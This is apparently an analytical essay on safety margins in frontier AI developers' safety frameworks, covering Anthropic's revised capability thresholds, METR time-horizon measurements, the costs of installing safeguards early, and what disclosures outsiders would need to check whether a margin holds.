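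Anthropic has revised some of its thresholds. In 2023, its warning test for autonomous capabilities used tasks that take experts two to eight hours, and a model that triggered it would have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company decided that the capabilities it had originally considered didn't require those safeguards, but it kept a test based on similar tasks as a checkpoint. If a model couldn't do a wide range of these tasks, Anthropic would conclude that it couldn't automate AI research either.

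By February 2026, METR had measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so a checkpoint at two to eight hours could no longer rule out much. Anthropic concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Despite this conclusion, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

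Later that month, Anthropic replaced this threshold with one based partly on whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. It clarified the definition in April because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. It revised the definition again in July, conceding that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

METR's autumn estimate was that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace. Anthropic's threshold also requires a doubling, although Version 3.4 refers to capabilities in general and adds conditions about the cause of the speed-up and whether it will continue. On pace alone, the estimate leaves no margin, and the true figure could be above or below the threshold. The 2025 rule would have required Anthropic to treat an unresolved case like this as a crossing, but under Version 3.4 the threshold counts as met if the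 company determines that it is. Much of the burden of proof has therefore shifted back to showing that the threshold has been crossed.

Revising a threshold can be reasonable, and Anthropic gave its reasons. But a developer that raises the threshold whenever its models come close will always appear to have a margin. To prevent this, the developer could report each model's distance from both the old and new thresholds for at least one round of tests.

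### What early safeguards cost

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes ways of grading company policies from A to F. One of the grading questions is whether a policy has adequate safety margins. The paper's two examples of how a company could create a margin are putting safeguards in place before a model reaches the threshold that requires them and using stronger safeguards than the threshold requires.

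Installing safeguards early helps if the model turns out to be more capable than its developer thought, or improves faster than expected. It doesn't help if the safeguards are too weak, because attackers will get around them no matter when they were installed. Stronger safeguards help in both situations, but they usually cost more.

Alaga and colleagues warn that the burden of robustness may turn out to be too great for the reduction in risk. In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic expected its stronger security standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. If the company couldn't implement the required safeguards in time, it might have to block some of a model's answers, replace the model with a less capable one, or, as a last resort, withdraw the model or delete the files that hold it.

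OpenAI's rule led it to pause internal work on Astra in August 2026 where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. Safeguards for the Critical level apply during development as well as after release, so treating a model as Critical too early can delay research, including safety research.

The cost also depends on how long the safeguards run before they are needed. If the developer installs them three doublings early, they run for 21 months before they are needed when the time horizon doubles every seven months, but for only 11 months when it doubles every 3.6 months. Faster growth therefore makes early safeguards cheaper as well as more important. Slow growth strengthens the case for waiting, provided the developer can measure growth well enough to know that it is slow.

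Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a false alarm could have halted training. The company would have paused after an alarm if the next safeguards weren't ready. If it then found that the test had been too cautious, it would have had to build a new test and update the policy before resuming. If its tests became so uninformative that it could no longer show that any new model was below a threshold, the rule would no longer help it tell models apart.

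### Numbers, triggers or judgments

The argument for a numerical margin is that others can check whether the company kept to it. Anthropic's sixfold buffer helped in this way even though it failed. Without a stated buffer, the company could not have reported in 2024 that some of its tests had not established it. It would be much harder to discover that a model had not been "sufficiently" far below a threshold.

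Anthropic argues against setting a numerical buffer for now. In the changelog to Version 3.4, it says that the science of evaluations isn't mature enough to predict the precise buffer a developer needs, and that specific methods can become outdated when researchers discover new techniques. It still calls such a buffer an aspirational goal.

A trigger, such as DeepMind's alert threshold, ties a decision to an observation, so a company doesn't have to forecast everything at the start. Mengesha's proposal for registered response plans relies on triggers for the same reason. But somebody has to choose the test and the score that activates the trigger. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or be overly conservative, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

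Judgment avoids these problems because decision-makers can use all the evidence they have, including evidence that nobody expected when the policy was written. Anthropic found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models and now prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should make. It acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

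In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a written safety argument may look coherent even though nobody making the decision properly understands it. This can happen because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and increasingly use AI to produce documents. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they can explain and challenge the argument, and to list what they don't understand. They tried the method on two scenarios but haven't yet tested whether it measures a real decision-maker's understanding.

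A policy without a numerical margin makes errors harder to notice, even though critics are right that no one can justify a precise number. A developer could state a provisional number, give its reasons, and treat it as a minimum, using judgment only to widen the margin. It could revise the number between rounds of testing, but only before seeing the next results. These choices also matter outside the companies because, according to GovAI, their frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

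### What outsiders would need to test a margin

Developers already produce much of the necessary information. Anthropic planned internal forecasts of its models' capabilities as early as 2023, and METR (2025) includes a section on estimated timelines to higher risk levels in an example framework based mainly on the EU code. Publishing such forecasts before each test, and the results under every reasonable scoring rule afterwards, would expose errors in growth and measurement. To test the margin itself, outsiders would also need:

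- the score at which the test raises an alarm and the score the developer associates with danger, both published before the test
- the results of attempts to break the safeguards, with the skill and time the attackers needed
- the dates on which the developer decided to add safeguards and on which they began working

Some of these details could help an attacker or a competitor, so a developer could show them to independent reviewers and publish the rest. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic requires external review when a report covers a model above its AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must have access to almost everything, and they publish their findings. For models below that threshold, external review is mostly optional. Barrett and colleagues also observe that developers don't publish safety cases that business customers could use in their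 own safety arguments.

Suppose a developer published a measured horizon of 40 hours, a capability limit of 320 hours and a forecast of 1.7 doublings over six months. If a test six months later gave 200 hours, outsiders could calculate that the horizon had grown by 2.3 doublings, that the forecast was 0.6 doublings too low, and that the remaining margin was 0.7 doublings. If the record also showed that new safeguards took four months to build, outsiders could see that starting to build them then would be too late, because at the pace of the previous six months the horizon would grow by another 1.5 doublings before they were ready, more than the remaining margin.
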